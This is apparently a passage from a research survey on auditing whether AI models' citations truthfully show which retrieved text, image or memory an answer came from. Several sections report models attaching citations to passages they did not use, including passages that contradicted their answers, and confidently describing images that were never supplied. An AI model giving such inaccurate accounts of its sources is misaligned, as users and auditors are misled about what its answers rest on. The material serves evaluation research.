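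The evidence for newer judges is better. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as the judge, and its citation scores correlated with those of three human annotators at 0.90 or higher on 160 cases, all with visual sources. A second judge, Qwen3.6-27B, ranked the models in almost the same order. These results justify using the judge to rank models, but they give less reason to trust its verdict on a single citation, because errors that cancel out over a benchmark still mislead the user who relies on that citation.

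Checking citations automatically is harder for video than for text. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) splits each sentence into small claims and checks every claim against the cited material. On text reports, its automatic citation score ranked systems much as human raters did (a Kendall's tau of 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). On video, the figure was 0.27, although the human raters there accepted support from any relevant video, not just the cited one. Martin and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the model that does the checking. They also found that people's overall ratings of an answer's quality had almost no relation to whether the videos supported its claims, so those ratings can't replace this check.

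One possible remedy is to match the check to the type of image. *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) sorts the images in a research report into photographs, data charts, text-heavy charts and diagrams, and tests each type differently.

### Text inside and around images

A model that cites "Figure 3" may be citing the caption rather than the image. Hu and colleagues ran their benchmark with and without captions. Captions raised GPT-4o's citation F1 from 76.5 to 87.4, while its source F1 rose by only 1.1 points. GPT-4o was hardly better at choosing the listed sources, but the judge found more support in the ones it chose, and some of that support may have come from the captions. For GPT-4o-mini, however, captions lowered citation F1 by 6 points.

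Page scans are also hard to classify as images or text, since they mostly show text. Zhou and colleagues turned a set of text passages into images. When they gave two models the original text instead, citation F1 rose from 21 to 23 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but fell from 59 to 54 for Qwen3-VL-30B. The gap between text and images in the other benchmarks may therefore come more from charts and photographs than from the image format itself. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant can cite pictures should report results for pictures separately from those for scanned pages, and should say whether the judge saw the captions.

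### Relevant sources and overstated claims

A source can be about the right subject and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage that puts the reproduction number of Ebola at typically 1.5 to 2.0, cited for the claim that it is 2.0. They wrote 198 pairs of claims, each pair tied to one passage. The passage supports the first claim in each pair, but the second goes slightly too far, for instance by turning "may" into "will" or a link into a cause.

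Four model judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored both the careful claim and the overstated one. With an ordinary instruction to check for support, they failed to score the careful claim higher in 47.2% of cases, while counting shared words failed in only 32.8%. This comparison somewhat favors word counting, because ties count as failures and are common when the judges' labels convert to only three scores. But a tie still means that the judge rated the overstatement as highly as the careful claim. When the judges were told to consider how strong a claim the passage justifies, their failure rate fell to 24.5%.

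Wang and colleagues tested only text, and images leave even more room for overstatement. The plaque in the library example reads only "1907", which could be the year builders laid the foundation stone or the year the library opened. A strict judge might therefore accept it only as partial support for "completed in 1907".

The wording of the judge's instructions matters as much as the choice of judge. Hu and colleagues' instructions count a statement as fully supported if "most information in the statement" is supported, so a small exaggeration can pass. Zhou and colleagues require support for every point.

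Long sentences can also hide which source belongs to which claim, as when a sentence makes two claims and lists two sources at the end. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) found this pattern in 71 of 89 cases with several citations. It addresses this by splitting the sentence into single facts and testing each citation against each fact. This requires more judge calls but shows which claim lacks support.

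### Support without use

A citation of the photograph could get the maximum on all these scores even if the model took the year from the encyclopedia passage or from memory.

Some evaluation tools do not distinguish between a source that supports the answer and one the model used. *MRAG-Suite* (Ji, 2025) marks a retrieved image or passage as "used" if it supports at least one claim in the answer. A photograph that the model ignored would still count as used if a plaque in it agreed with the answer. The tool also has a "self-knowledge" score, meant to count supported claims that did not rely on retrieval. But it calls a claim supported only when a retrieved item backs it, so by the published formula this score is always zero.

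Models can answer some of these questions without the sources. Zhou and colleagues removed all the documents from four of their datasets and asked two models the questions alone. Correctness scores ranged from 5 to 20 out of 100, including any lucky guesses. With the documents restored, a model could still answer from memory and cite a document that supports the answer, and Abbas and colleagues found that support checkers miss answers from memory. MCiteBench makes such answers less likely by using papers from after the training cutoff, but this doesn't show which of the five sources in the input the model used. To find that out, an auditor has to change the input and see whether the answer or the citation changes.

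## Planting the answer's words in another source

A planting test leaves the cited source alone and edits one that the model did not cite. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from several retrieved sources and cites them.
2. The auditor copies a few words of one cited statement into a source that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers the question again from the edited set, and the auditor checks whether the statement now cites the edited source.

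In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open text model, who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there and still supported the answer.

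If a citation reports where an answer came from, adding a few of the answer's words to another source shouldn't change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. But a model that picks its citation after answering, by looking for matching words, could easily cite the edited source.

### The original experiment

Wallat and colleagues introduced the test in December 2024. They ran Command R+ on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five short passages for each question. Command R+ marks the exact words each citation covers, often just a name, and the researchers planted those words in three kinds of document. The counts below come from the published version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025).

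| Document that received the words | Tests | Statement came back | Model cited the edited document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of the cases in which the original statement came back, because the researchers discarded the rest.

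The citation does not always move to the planted text in these tests. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, Command R+ answered Carl Weathers and cited two documents. The researchers then added a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, with "Carl Weathers" at the end. The model cited this passage too, which is plainly a bad citation, but it kept the original two.

Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the edited documents might contain the claim. When the model had cited an edited document, they gave it only that document. The model repeated its original statement in 14% to 21% of these cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it saw documents it had originally cited. They conclude that most of the edited documents do not contain the claim. That seems right for a Nixon speech, but the check is noisy because the model usually failed to repeat its statement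 even from the documents it had originally cited.

### The no-planting control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026, as part of a comparison between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and search agents trained from it. They added a control that the original lacked. The raw rate is how often the model cites the edited source, but the model might have cited some of those sources anyway. They therefore subtract the rate without the planted words:

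attributable rate = *P*(cite | planted) − *P*(cite | control)

Their main variant adds words to a retrieved passage that the original answer did not cite. The control removes those words, which restores the original input exactly. Because the model always picks the most probable next token, it then produces the original answer, which does not cite the passage. The control rate is therefore 0 by construction, and the raw rate needs no correction.

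In another variant, the researchers add words to a passage that the answer already cites for a different sentence. If the scorer accepts a citation anywhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because they chose the passage for being cited. The raw rates were 79% to 90%, which looks like severe post-rationalisation, but subtracting the control gives −10 to −21 percentage points. With a control of 100%, the difference can never be positive and only counts answers that stopped citing the passage after the edit, so the negative numbers aren't evidence of good citing either.

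The problem disappears when the scorer checks only the sentence that supplied the planted words. The control then falls to almost 0, and the attributable rates are 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked for a citation on the same statement, so the 100% control does not account for their 55%.

The random variant needs a control because it replaces a whole passage with one from another question, and the model might cite the new passage even without the planted words. This happened in only 17 of 7,625 control runs across the base model and the agents.

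The base model's attributable rates were:

| Dataset | Uncited passage | 95% interval | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.4 to 17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 6.2 to 12.0 | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 11.8 to 18.2 | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.8 to 3.9 | 2.1% |

The first three datasets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses web text and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell whether the source or the length lowers the rate. Since the same model scores 2.9% on one dataset and 14.8% on another, a rate from a single dataset is weak evidence about the model in general.

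The intervals account for statements from the same answer not being independent. RAGTruth's 864 tested statements come from at most 291 answers, about three each, and the statements in an answer share the same passages. Treating them as 864 separate observations would make the result look more precise than it is. Khan and Bhuyan draw whole questions at random, with replacement, and recompute the rate. They repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This matters most for statements involving passages already cited elsewhere in the answer. QAMPARI has 123 of these statements, from at most 43 questions, which is too few for a reliable interval.

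### Filtering by repeated words

Wallat and colleagues kept only answers that repeated the original statement, because a citation for a new statement can't be compared with a citation for the old one. This repetition isn't a sign that the planted words had an effect. Khan and Bhuyan found that with nothing planted, the same four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers because the model had written them the first time.

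The filter also changes the rate. Command R+ cited the edited document in 273 of the 476 cases that passed the filter (57%). Those 273 cases are 39% of all 702 tests, but this lower figure counts every discarded answer as an unmoved citation, which may be too generous to the model.

Khan and Bhuyan keep every test. They find the sentence in the new answer that best matches the old sentence by word overlap, then check what that match cites. The two sentences need to share only 30% of their combined distinct words. This keeps reworded answers in the sample, although it could sometimes pair sentences that make different claims.

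### Why one rate is 57% and the other 14%

Both figures come from Natural Questions and from planting in uncited documents, but the experiments differ in almost every other respect.

| | Wallat and colleagues | Khan and Bhuyan |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Command R+, 104 billion parameters, trained for RAG | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, about 7 billion parameters |
| Prompt | Cohere's template, which selects documents and drafts an answer before citing | A single instruction to answer only from the passages |
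| Citations | Any number, about three documents per statement | Exactly one per sentence |
| Planted words | The words that the model marked as cited | The four consecutive words with the most characters |
| Edited source | Uncited, but judged relevant by the model | Any retrieved passage that the answer did not cite |
| Cases counted | Only those where the statement came back | All |

The number of citations allowed is probably one of the more important differences. Command R+ could add the edited document to its existing citations, as it did with the Nixon speech. Qwen had to give up its original citation to cite the edited passage, so it was less likely to fail the test. The choice of source may matter too, because planted words are more likely to draw a citation to a document the model has already identified as relevant.

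The filter accounts for at most the drop from 57% to 39%. Neither paper varies the other factors one at a time, so each factor's share of the remaining gap is unknown. The two rates are therefore not evidence that the larger model cites less faithfully, or that models improved between 2024 and 2026.

Khan and Bhuyan's sample is also selective. Of 499 Natural Questions items, the base model declined to answer 149, and 35 of its answers broke the citation format. The 14.0% figure is therefore based on 371 statements from the remaining 315 answers.

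### Does a moved citation show that the first one was false?

The test doesn't establish the rates of unfaithful citation that both papers draw from it. Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and Khan and Bhuyan write that roughly one in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions.

The test directly shows that the citation responds to matching words. This fits van Dort and Heuss's finding that matching names helped to drive citing inside Llama. But a citation chosen by matching words can still be true, because a model that copies a sentence from a passage will often find its best match in that passage. In the first Ledger run, the model may have read the name in passage 1 and cited that passage correctly. The second run can't rule that out, because it used different input.

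A moved citation counts against the original only if false citations move more often than true ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 citations are false, and consider two invented models:

| | False citations that move | True citations that move | All that move | False share of those that move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 14% of 20 = 2.8 | 14% of 80 = 11.2 | 14 | 20% |
| Model B | 50% of 20 = 10 | 5% of 80 = 4 | 14 | 71% |

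Both models would have a planting rate of 14%. For model B, a moved citation is strong evidence that the original was false. For model A, the chance that the original was false stays at 20%, the same as for all its citations. Neither paper measures how often true and false citations each move, so it is unknown which model Qwen resembles.

A citation that doesn't move can still be false. A model could answer "Heath Ledger" from memory and keep citing the Ledger article because it still looks like the best match. In the table, 10 of model B's false citations don't move.

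Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that the model may cite the edited passage because it is following instructions. The prompt tells it to answer only from the passages, and after the edit, the words really are in that passage. This is plausible in the Ledger case because the plot summary already mentions the Joker, so adding "Heath Ledger plays the" nearly completes the claim. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how many of their cases are like this.

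The planted words might also change how the model reaches its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes this doesn't happen. If the name planted at the end of the Nixon speech helped the model produce "Carl Weathers" the second time, then its citation of the speech reflects a real influence, even though the speech is very poor evidence for the answer.

To find out whether the first citation was false, an auditor has to test the source it names. *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) did this for 418 cited answers from one model by changing the value in the passage that held the answer. Only 1.5% of the citations named a passage that the answer did not depend on. The model and questions differ from those in the planting tests, so this result does not refute the 57%, but it does show that the two kinds of measurement can give very different results.

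### Planting in captions and pictures

In the library example, the assistant cites the photograph of the plaque for "1907". An auditor could add "completed in 1907" to the caption of the reading-room picture, or draw the words onto that picture, and ask the question again. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either test. The closest experiments measure whether answers follow words in an image, but do not measure citations.

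The caption version would be simple to run because it only adds text, but the result would be harder to interpret. If the citation moves to the picture, the model may be responding only to the caption. When page scans come with machine-read text, the auditor could edit the text, the page image, or both, and see which edits move the citation.

Drawing words onto a picture also covers part of it and adds new edges, which might affect the model whatever the words say. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) separated these effects from the effect of the wording. Overlays such as "Answer is X" disrupted answers at a rate of 19.2%, compared with 6.4% for random text and 4.3% for an empty box. A planting test would need the same two comparisons. Its rates may differ, because planted words always come from the model's own answer, which those overlays never named.

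How the words are drawn also affects the result. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) tried several overlay designs and found that for six models, a new design changed answers 1.6 to 2.3 times as often as predicted from a single earlier design. An auditor should therefore use several designs and first check that the model can read the words in each. Otherwise, the citation may stay the same only because the model couldn't read the words.

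Words in pictures are likely to attract some citations, since they strongly affect answers. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) drew wrong answer options onto video frames, and even the large Qwen3-VL-235B lost 41.8 points of accuracy on one benchmark.

But a passage shown as an image may influence a model more or less than the same passage given as plain text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave 13 models a passage that contradicted their memory, either as text or as an image of that text. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently followed the image version about 2.5 times as often as the text version. On another, a small LLaVA model followed the text about twice as often as the image. On the first dataset, when a text and an image supported different wrong answers, reversing their order changed which one 8 of the 13 models favoured.

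An image version of the planting test should put the same words in a passage, a caption and a picture, each in a separate run, and vary the order of the sources. MCiteBench, from Hu and colleagues, would be a convenient place to start. Because models can cite several items per sentence in that benchmark, the scorer should record whether the model cited the edited item instead of the item it originally cited or in addition to it.

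## Changing a fact in the sources

A planting test edits a source that the model did not cite, so it can't show whether the answer depended on the source that the model did cite. A substitution test changes the fact itself. In the library example, where the assistant answers "1907" and cites the photograph of the plaque, an auditor would:

1. find a value that appears in both the answer and the sources, here 1907;
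2. drop the case if the user's question also contains that value, because the model could read it there;
3. replace the value with a false one, such as 1912, everywhere it occurs in the sources;
4. ask the question again.

If the model now answers 1912, it took the year from the sources. If it still answers 1907, it took the year from memory, since 1907 no longer appears in its input. Any other answer does not show which it used.

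Because the auditor changes every copy of the fact, the result can show whether the model relied on memory or on the sources, but not which source it followed. To find that out, the auditor needs another run in which the plaque and the encyclopedia passage give different false years.

### How often answers come from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas and colleagues ran the test on six open text models. They used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for long answers, with five retrieved passages per question. Their program can replace only numbers, such as years, and 542 to 613 of the 800 answers contained a number it could edit.

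| Model | Claims from memory | Share | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6 to 2.6 | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5 to 9.3 | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1 to 11.2 | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0 to 11.2 | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4 to 16.9 | 50 of 56 |
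| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6 to 19.4 | 66 of 70 |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with size, although most of the evidence is the gap between the two smallest models and the largest. Llama's rate is nearly double that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so training seems to matter at least as much as size. All of these models are much smaller than those behind commercial assistants, and the trend may not continue that far. An auditor could check whether it does, because the test requires only a second answer and control over the sources.

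Most of these memory claims carried a citation. For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages dated the film to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B wrote 1977 and cited three of them. A user who opened those passages would notice the mismatch. Without the edit, the date in the passages would be 1977, and the same citations would appear to support the answer.

The rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 5.4% with no worked examples in the prompt and 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved passages made no clear difference. Rates were lower on two other question sets, but these had only four and three memory claims, too few to support a firm conclusion. These figures can't be compared with the planting rates, which count moved citations rather than answers from memory.

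### Choosing the false value

The share of claims from memory was higher when the researchers changed years by larger amounts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when years moved by 2 to 5, 8.2% for 18 to 40 (the default), and 16.3% for 120 to 200. For the 14B model, the shares were 8.5%, 13.3% and 17.6%.

This is a problem if the rate is meant to show where the original answer came from. The model gave that answer before the edit, so its origin can't depend on how far the year was moved. The rate must partly measure how readily the model rejects an implausible date. Abbas and colleagues accept this and describe the quantity as "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the smallest edits come closest to testing origin.

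Some of their edits were very implausible. The program treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied all others, which moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866. The model still answered 1037, and the test correctly counted this as an answer from memory. But the answer was also sensible, because a medieval empire could not have been founded in the nineteenth century.

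Between 19% and 24% of the records were undecided because the answer contained neither the true value nor the false one. The 14B model had about 545 records, of which 420 were decided. The share of all its answers that came from memory would be about 10% if none of the undecided answers did, and about 33% if all of them did.

Answers that contained both values were also initially classed as undecided. In 140 records, the 14B model gave both values and objected to the source. Llama did this five times and Qwen2.5-7B once. Qwen2.5-7B also reported, without comment, that Apple released the first iPhone in 1967. The 14B model objected more often to large edits (193 cases) than to small ones (43).

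The researchers counted answers that followed the passage while objecting to it as following the sources. Leaving these answers out would raise the 14B model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three annotators judged 120 of the model's answers and tended to attribute answers of this kind to memory instead. Their majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20 answers, 18 of which they attributed to memory. Of those 18, 15 followed the passage while objecting to it.

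The automatic label correctly attributes the false value to the passages, the only place the model could have got it. But the answer as a whole draws on both sources, and the model reports this to the user. For truthful attribution, that is better than either of the two answers the test was designed to detect. An auditor should report such answers as a separate group.

### Copies that the auditor misses

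An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because the program edited the text of each passage but not its title. In a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics", the program could change every 2016 in the text to 2029 and leave the true year in the title. A model that read the title and answered 2016 had used the source, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

Human annotators exposed the mistake. They disagreed with 18 of 97 automatic labels, 15 times for this reason. Abbas and colleagues rechecked the supposed memory answers and found the true value still visible in a title or in the question in 31% to 95% of them, depending on the test run. Correcting this cut the rate of memory answers from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers each, the rate fell from 16.2% to 2.4%. The uncorrected rates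 were all between 12% and 22%, and the researchers at first took that consistency for a real finding.

With images, the original value can remain in more places. An auditor who edits the photograph so that the library's plaque reads 1912 also has to change the caption, the alt text (the written description that a web page attaches to an image), and any machine-read text that the system passes to the model with the picture. In a chart, one value can appear both as a printed label and as the height of a bar. If the auditor changes only the label, a model that reads the bar against the axis will seem to be answering from memory. *One Fact, Many Places* found that documents often repeat a fact in another modality, so a search of the text alone can miss copies.

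Searching for "1907" also misses clues that imply the year, such as a sentence about the library's centenary in 2007. *FIDES* (2026) builds edited passages for a different purpose, but it uses a stricter rule that would help here. Someone who sees only the edited passage must reach a different answer from someone relying on general knowledge. The auditor could give the edited sources to a person who has never heard of the library and ask for the year. If that person answers 1907, the sources still contain a clue to the original date.

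### Why support checkers can't tell the difference

It would take less work to run an entailment checker, a model that scores whether one text follows from another, and treat poorly supported claims as likely to come from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried this on the answers from the edited passages. They measured how often the checker scored a randomly chosen claim from memory lower than a randomly chosen claim from the passages. Guessing would give 50%. Their main checker's results ranged from 45% to 55% across the six models, and none was distinguishable from chance. Three other checkers did no better overall.

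Scoring only the cited passage didn't help either. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the claimed value for 0 of 35 memory claims and for 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. Yet the average support score was higher for the memory claims (0.33 compared with 0.21).

The paper's explanation is that the model picks a citation to agree with its answer. This fits what happens in ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would find nothing wrong.

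It doesn't explain this experiment, though, because the edited passages contradicted the memory claims. A checker that compared "1977" with "1952" would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers seem to have matched the shared subject without comparing the numbers. A stronger checker would probably do better on edited passages, but it would be no more useful on unedited ones, where there is no mismatch to find.

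### Giving image, text and memory different answers

When a question includes an image, an auditor has to separate at least three possible origins of the answer, including the image, the text and what the model already knows. *VTK-Bench* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this by having each origin support a different answer. For example, a picture might show a drone with eight propellers, while the question mentions six and most drones have four. The model has to choose one of the three numbers.

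The benchmark has 300 items. Before the conflict, each model has to pass two checks on an item. It must give the usual answer when it sees an ordinary picture with matching text, and again when it gets a question about the subject with no picture. Between 94% and 98% of items passed, depending on the model. Each of these then appears in two conflict runs, with different pairings of picture and text. Lu and colleagues tested 11 open models, including these:

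| Model | Followed the image | Followed the text | Followed memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 79.7% | 2.1% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69.9% | 1.8% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.9% | 6.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.7% | 10.5% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 37.6% | 14.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 17.9% | 39.6% | 42.5% |

All 11 models chose the memory answer more often than the text answer. In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were much less likely to follow the misleading text. They also used memory less, but that decline was smaller and uneven across model sizes.

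The memory figures may be too high, for two reasons. First, the memory answer is always option A, in both checks and both conflict runs, so a model that favours the first option would pass the checks and then appear to rely on memory. Lu and colleagues swap the positions of the image and text answers, but they would have to rotate all three answers to rule this out. Second, the checks use an ordinary picture, which the model could get right from memory without looking, so they don't show that it can read the unusual one. If it can't count eight propellers, it may fall back on four, and that answer would reflect a failure to read the picture as much as a preference for memory.

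The text figures don't apply to retrieved passages, because the misleading text is part of the question. A model may treat a remark in a question about a picture very differently from a document it has to cite.

It is also hard to tell whether larger commercial models are answering from memory or misreading the image. *Chartographer* (2026) changes values in charts and asks the same question again. On one edited chart, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all kept the old answer, and GPT-5.4's reasoning described the original chart in nearly the same words as before. The paper treats this as possible memorisation but doesn't rule out a visual error.

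Catapang (2026), in *When Image and Text Disagree*, comes closer to a working RAG system. The benchmark, CMC-Bench, has 3,768 instances built from questions about charts and from MMMU, a collection of college-level problems with images. It compares four conditions:

- the image and the text both support the correct answer;
- only the image does;
- only the text does;
- neither does.

When the image and text disagreed, the accuracy of the four open models fell by 0.17 to 0.46 compared with the first condition, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Catapang found that models often favour one modality instead of working out which source is right. Those that favour text did especially badly when only the image was correct.

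These accuracy figures don't show how often the models used memory. A correct answer in the second condition could come from the image or from training. The fourth condition is more informative, because a correct answer there can't come from either source. It could still come from reasoning or a lucky guess, particularly on the college-level problems.

CMC-Bench also shows why a substitution test should separate refusals from invented answers among its undecided cases. Qwen3-VL-4B declined to answer in 31.7% of conflicts, while Gemma-3n-E2B gave an answer that neither source supported in 51.9%. A substitution test would class both as undecided, although a refusal is far less harmful than an invented answer.

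A model that follows the text over a chart may give images less weight than text, or it may just read graphs badly. *Which Source Wins?* (2026) tests for this by pairing 229 charts with written reports that contradict them, then replacing each chart with a picture of a plain table containing the same figures. If the model now follows the picture, its difficulty was in reading the graph.

### Pictures of familiar things

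The library example involves another kind of conflict, in which the photograph shows what the question is about and a text supplies the fact. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested this with 37,970 false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks, such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Tokyo. The statement was always text, and the question then either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and recall the true fact. The table shows how often models gave the remembered answer for buildings.

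| Model | Country, named | Country, pictured | Completion year, named | Completion year, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2% | 83% | 0% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 81% | 83% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89% | 99% | 56% | 69% |

Showing the building instead of naming it often made the model more likely to answer from memory, in one case by 81 percentage points. Gemma-3-27B was the exception, with small differences on every type of fact. Jia, Du and colleagues also found that multimodal models tend to favour memory over outside evidence (*Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models*, 2026). On their project page, *MMKC-Bench*, they suggest this is because such models train mostly on single image-text pairs and get little practice at combining several sources.

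The type of fact also made a large difference. All five models in the table dropped a remembered completion year at least as often as a remembered country. This matters for the rates in *Cited but Unused*, which cover only numbers, because an assistant that rarely keeps a remembered year might still keep a remembered country. Some of the difference could come from the edits, since the false years were within about 20 years of the true ones and the false countries could be anywhere in the world.

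Selecting facts the model knows also raises the rates. FIDES uses the same kind of filter, and weak knowledge of the true answer was its most common reason for rejecting an item (38% of rejections). Figures from filtered sets apply to facts the model knows, so they shouldn't be taken as the share of all answers that come from memory.

### When the sources agree with memory

A substitution test makes the source disagree with what the model learned in training, a conflict that most questions don't involve. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that such conflicts are rare in text that systems actually retrieve, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their effect. Usually, the plaque reads 1907 and the model also learned that date in training.

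To see how much this matters, consider the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Abbas and colleagues also asked the questions with no sources, to see whether the model could produce the value by itself. Their percentages give these counts:

| Could the model give the value without sources? | Kept the true value after the edit | Followed the false value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 29 | 191 |
| No | 6 | 199 |

The 199 claims in the bottom row are good evidence that the model reads its sources, since it apparently had no other information to use. The 6 claims next to them are odd because the test attributes them to memory, although the model didn't produce the value when asked without sources. The passages may have helped the model recall the true value, or they may still have contained a clue to it.

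For the 191 claims that make up 45% of the total, the model had the value in memory but followed the edited passages. In the original run, it could have taken each value from the passages, from memory or from both, and the edit doesn't show which. A memory rate of 8.2% therefore doesn't show that the other 91.8% of claims had faithful citations.

There is also evidence that models rely more on memory when nothing contradicts it. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, looked for two directions in the internal activity of three open text models, one associated with memory and one with the supplied text. They measured how strongly each direction was present as the model wrote its answer. The answer aligned more with the text when memory and the text conflicted, and more with memory when they agreed.

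To check that the directions were meaningful, the researchers adjusted the two strengths by hand. In 83% to 96% of cases, the models then gave the same answers as when told which kind of knowledge to use. The comparison between conflict and agreement is less reliable, because most of the conflicts came from datasets of encyclopedic facts and most of the agreement from general reasoning and common-sense questions, which may lead models to use memory for other reasons.

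Paraselli and colleagues explain more directly how a conflict could change the process. When the question named the subject, the models detected the contradiction early and reduced activity in the layers that normally retrieve facts about it. Blocking the connection from the false statement to the name shifted the models back towards the remembered answer. Resetting the fact-retrieving layers to their state in the unblocked run reversed most of that shift. With pictures, the models seem to recognise the subject too late for this reduction to work, which fits their greater use of memory.

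If contradiction suppresses recall, a test that introduces a contradiction will understate how much the model uses memory the rest of the time. The test can also overstate memory use. A model might rely on the plaque when its date is 1907 but reject it when the date is changed to 1707, and the test would then record an answer from memory. Abbas and colleagues compared ten attribution methods on the same claims, and even the best signal reflected what the model knew more than what it used.

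The substitution test is better at measuring whether an assistant follows its sources when they differ from what it learned in training than whether it truthfully reports which source it used. This matters to someone whose documents contain a corrected date or a new price. To test it, an auditor should make small, plausible edits to several types of fact, and run each question once without sources to find the ones the model can answer correctly without them.

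## Withholding or degrading the image

A substitution test contradicts the model's memory, which may change how much the model relies on it. A withholding test avoids this by removing the source. In the library example, the auditor asks for the completion year with the photograph of the plaque and again without it. If the answer changes, the photograph probably influenced it. If the answer stays the same, the model could answer without the photograph but may still have used it when it was available.

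The auditor can leave the photograph's place empty or put something there, and each choice tests something different:

| In place of the photograph | If the answer is still "1907", the model did not need | If the answer changes, another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | any picture | The model noticed the gap and declined to answer |
| A black rectangle or random noise | any visible content | The model reacted to a strange input |
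| A picture of something else, such as an X-ray | a picture of a building | The model noticed the mismatch |
| A photograph of another library | a picture of this library | The model read something in the new picture |
| The same photograph, blurred step by step | the detail lost so far | The blur also hid the building |

The type of unsuitable image makes a large difference. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 1,000 questions with unsuitable images. The model answered as if the image fitted the question in 73.9% of cases with a black image, 37.5% with a wrong image from the same domain and 23.7% with one from another domain. Part of the gap between black and wrong images may come from the scoring, which excused the model if it correctly described the wrong image, whereas a black image gave it nothing to describe. All three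 rates are probably too high, because human reviewers confirmed only about 60% of the judge model's positive verdicts in a separate check.

The prompt matters too. In a smaller set of questions, an instruction to answer directly raised the model's overall rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

### Answers about images that were never there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt. Asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. Asked to identify a celestial object, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars, GPT-4.1 described Saturn and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon.

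The models the researchers tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. Mirages were rarer in the companies' chat products than through their APIs, until the researchers added the line "Number of attachments: 1" to the question. An auditor who tests only the chat product may therefore be measuring its safeguards as well as the model.

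Ahmed and colleagues suggest that models behave this way because ordinary training never shows them a question with its image missing, so nothing teaches them to decline. Their hypothesis is that the model fills the gap with the images that usually accompany such a question:

*p*(*a* | *q*, no image) = ∫ *p*(*a* | *q*, *v*) *p̂*(*v* | *q*) d*v*

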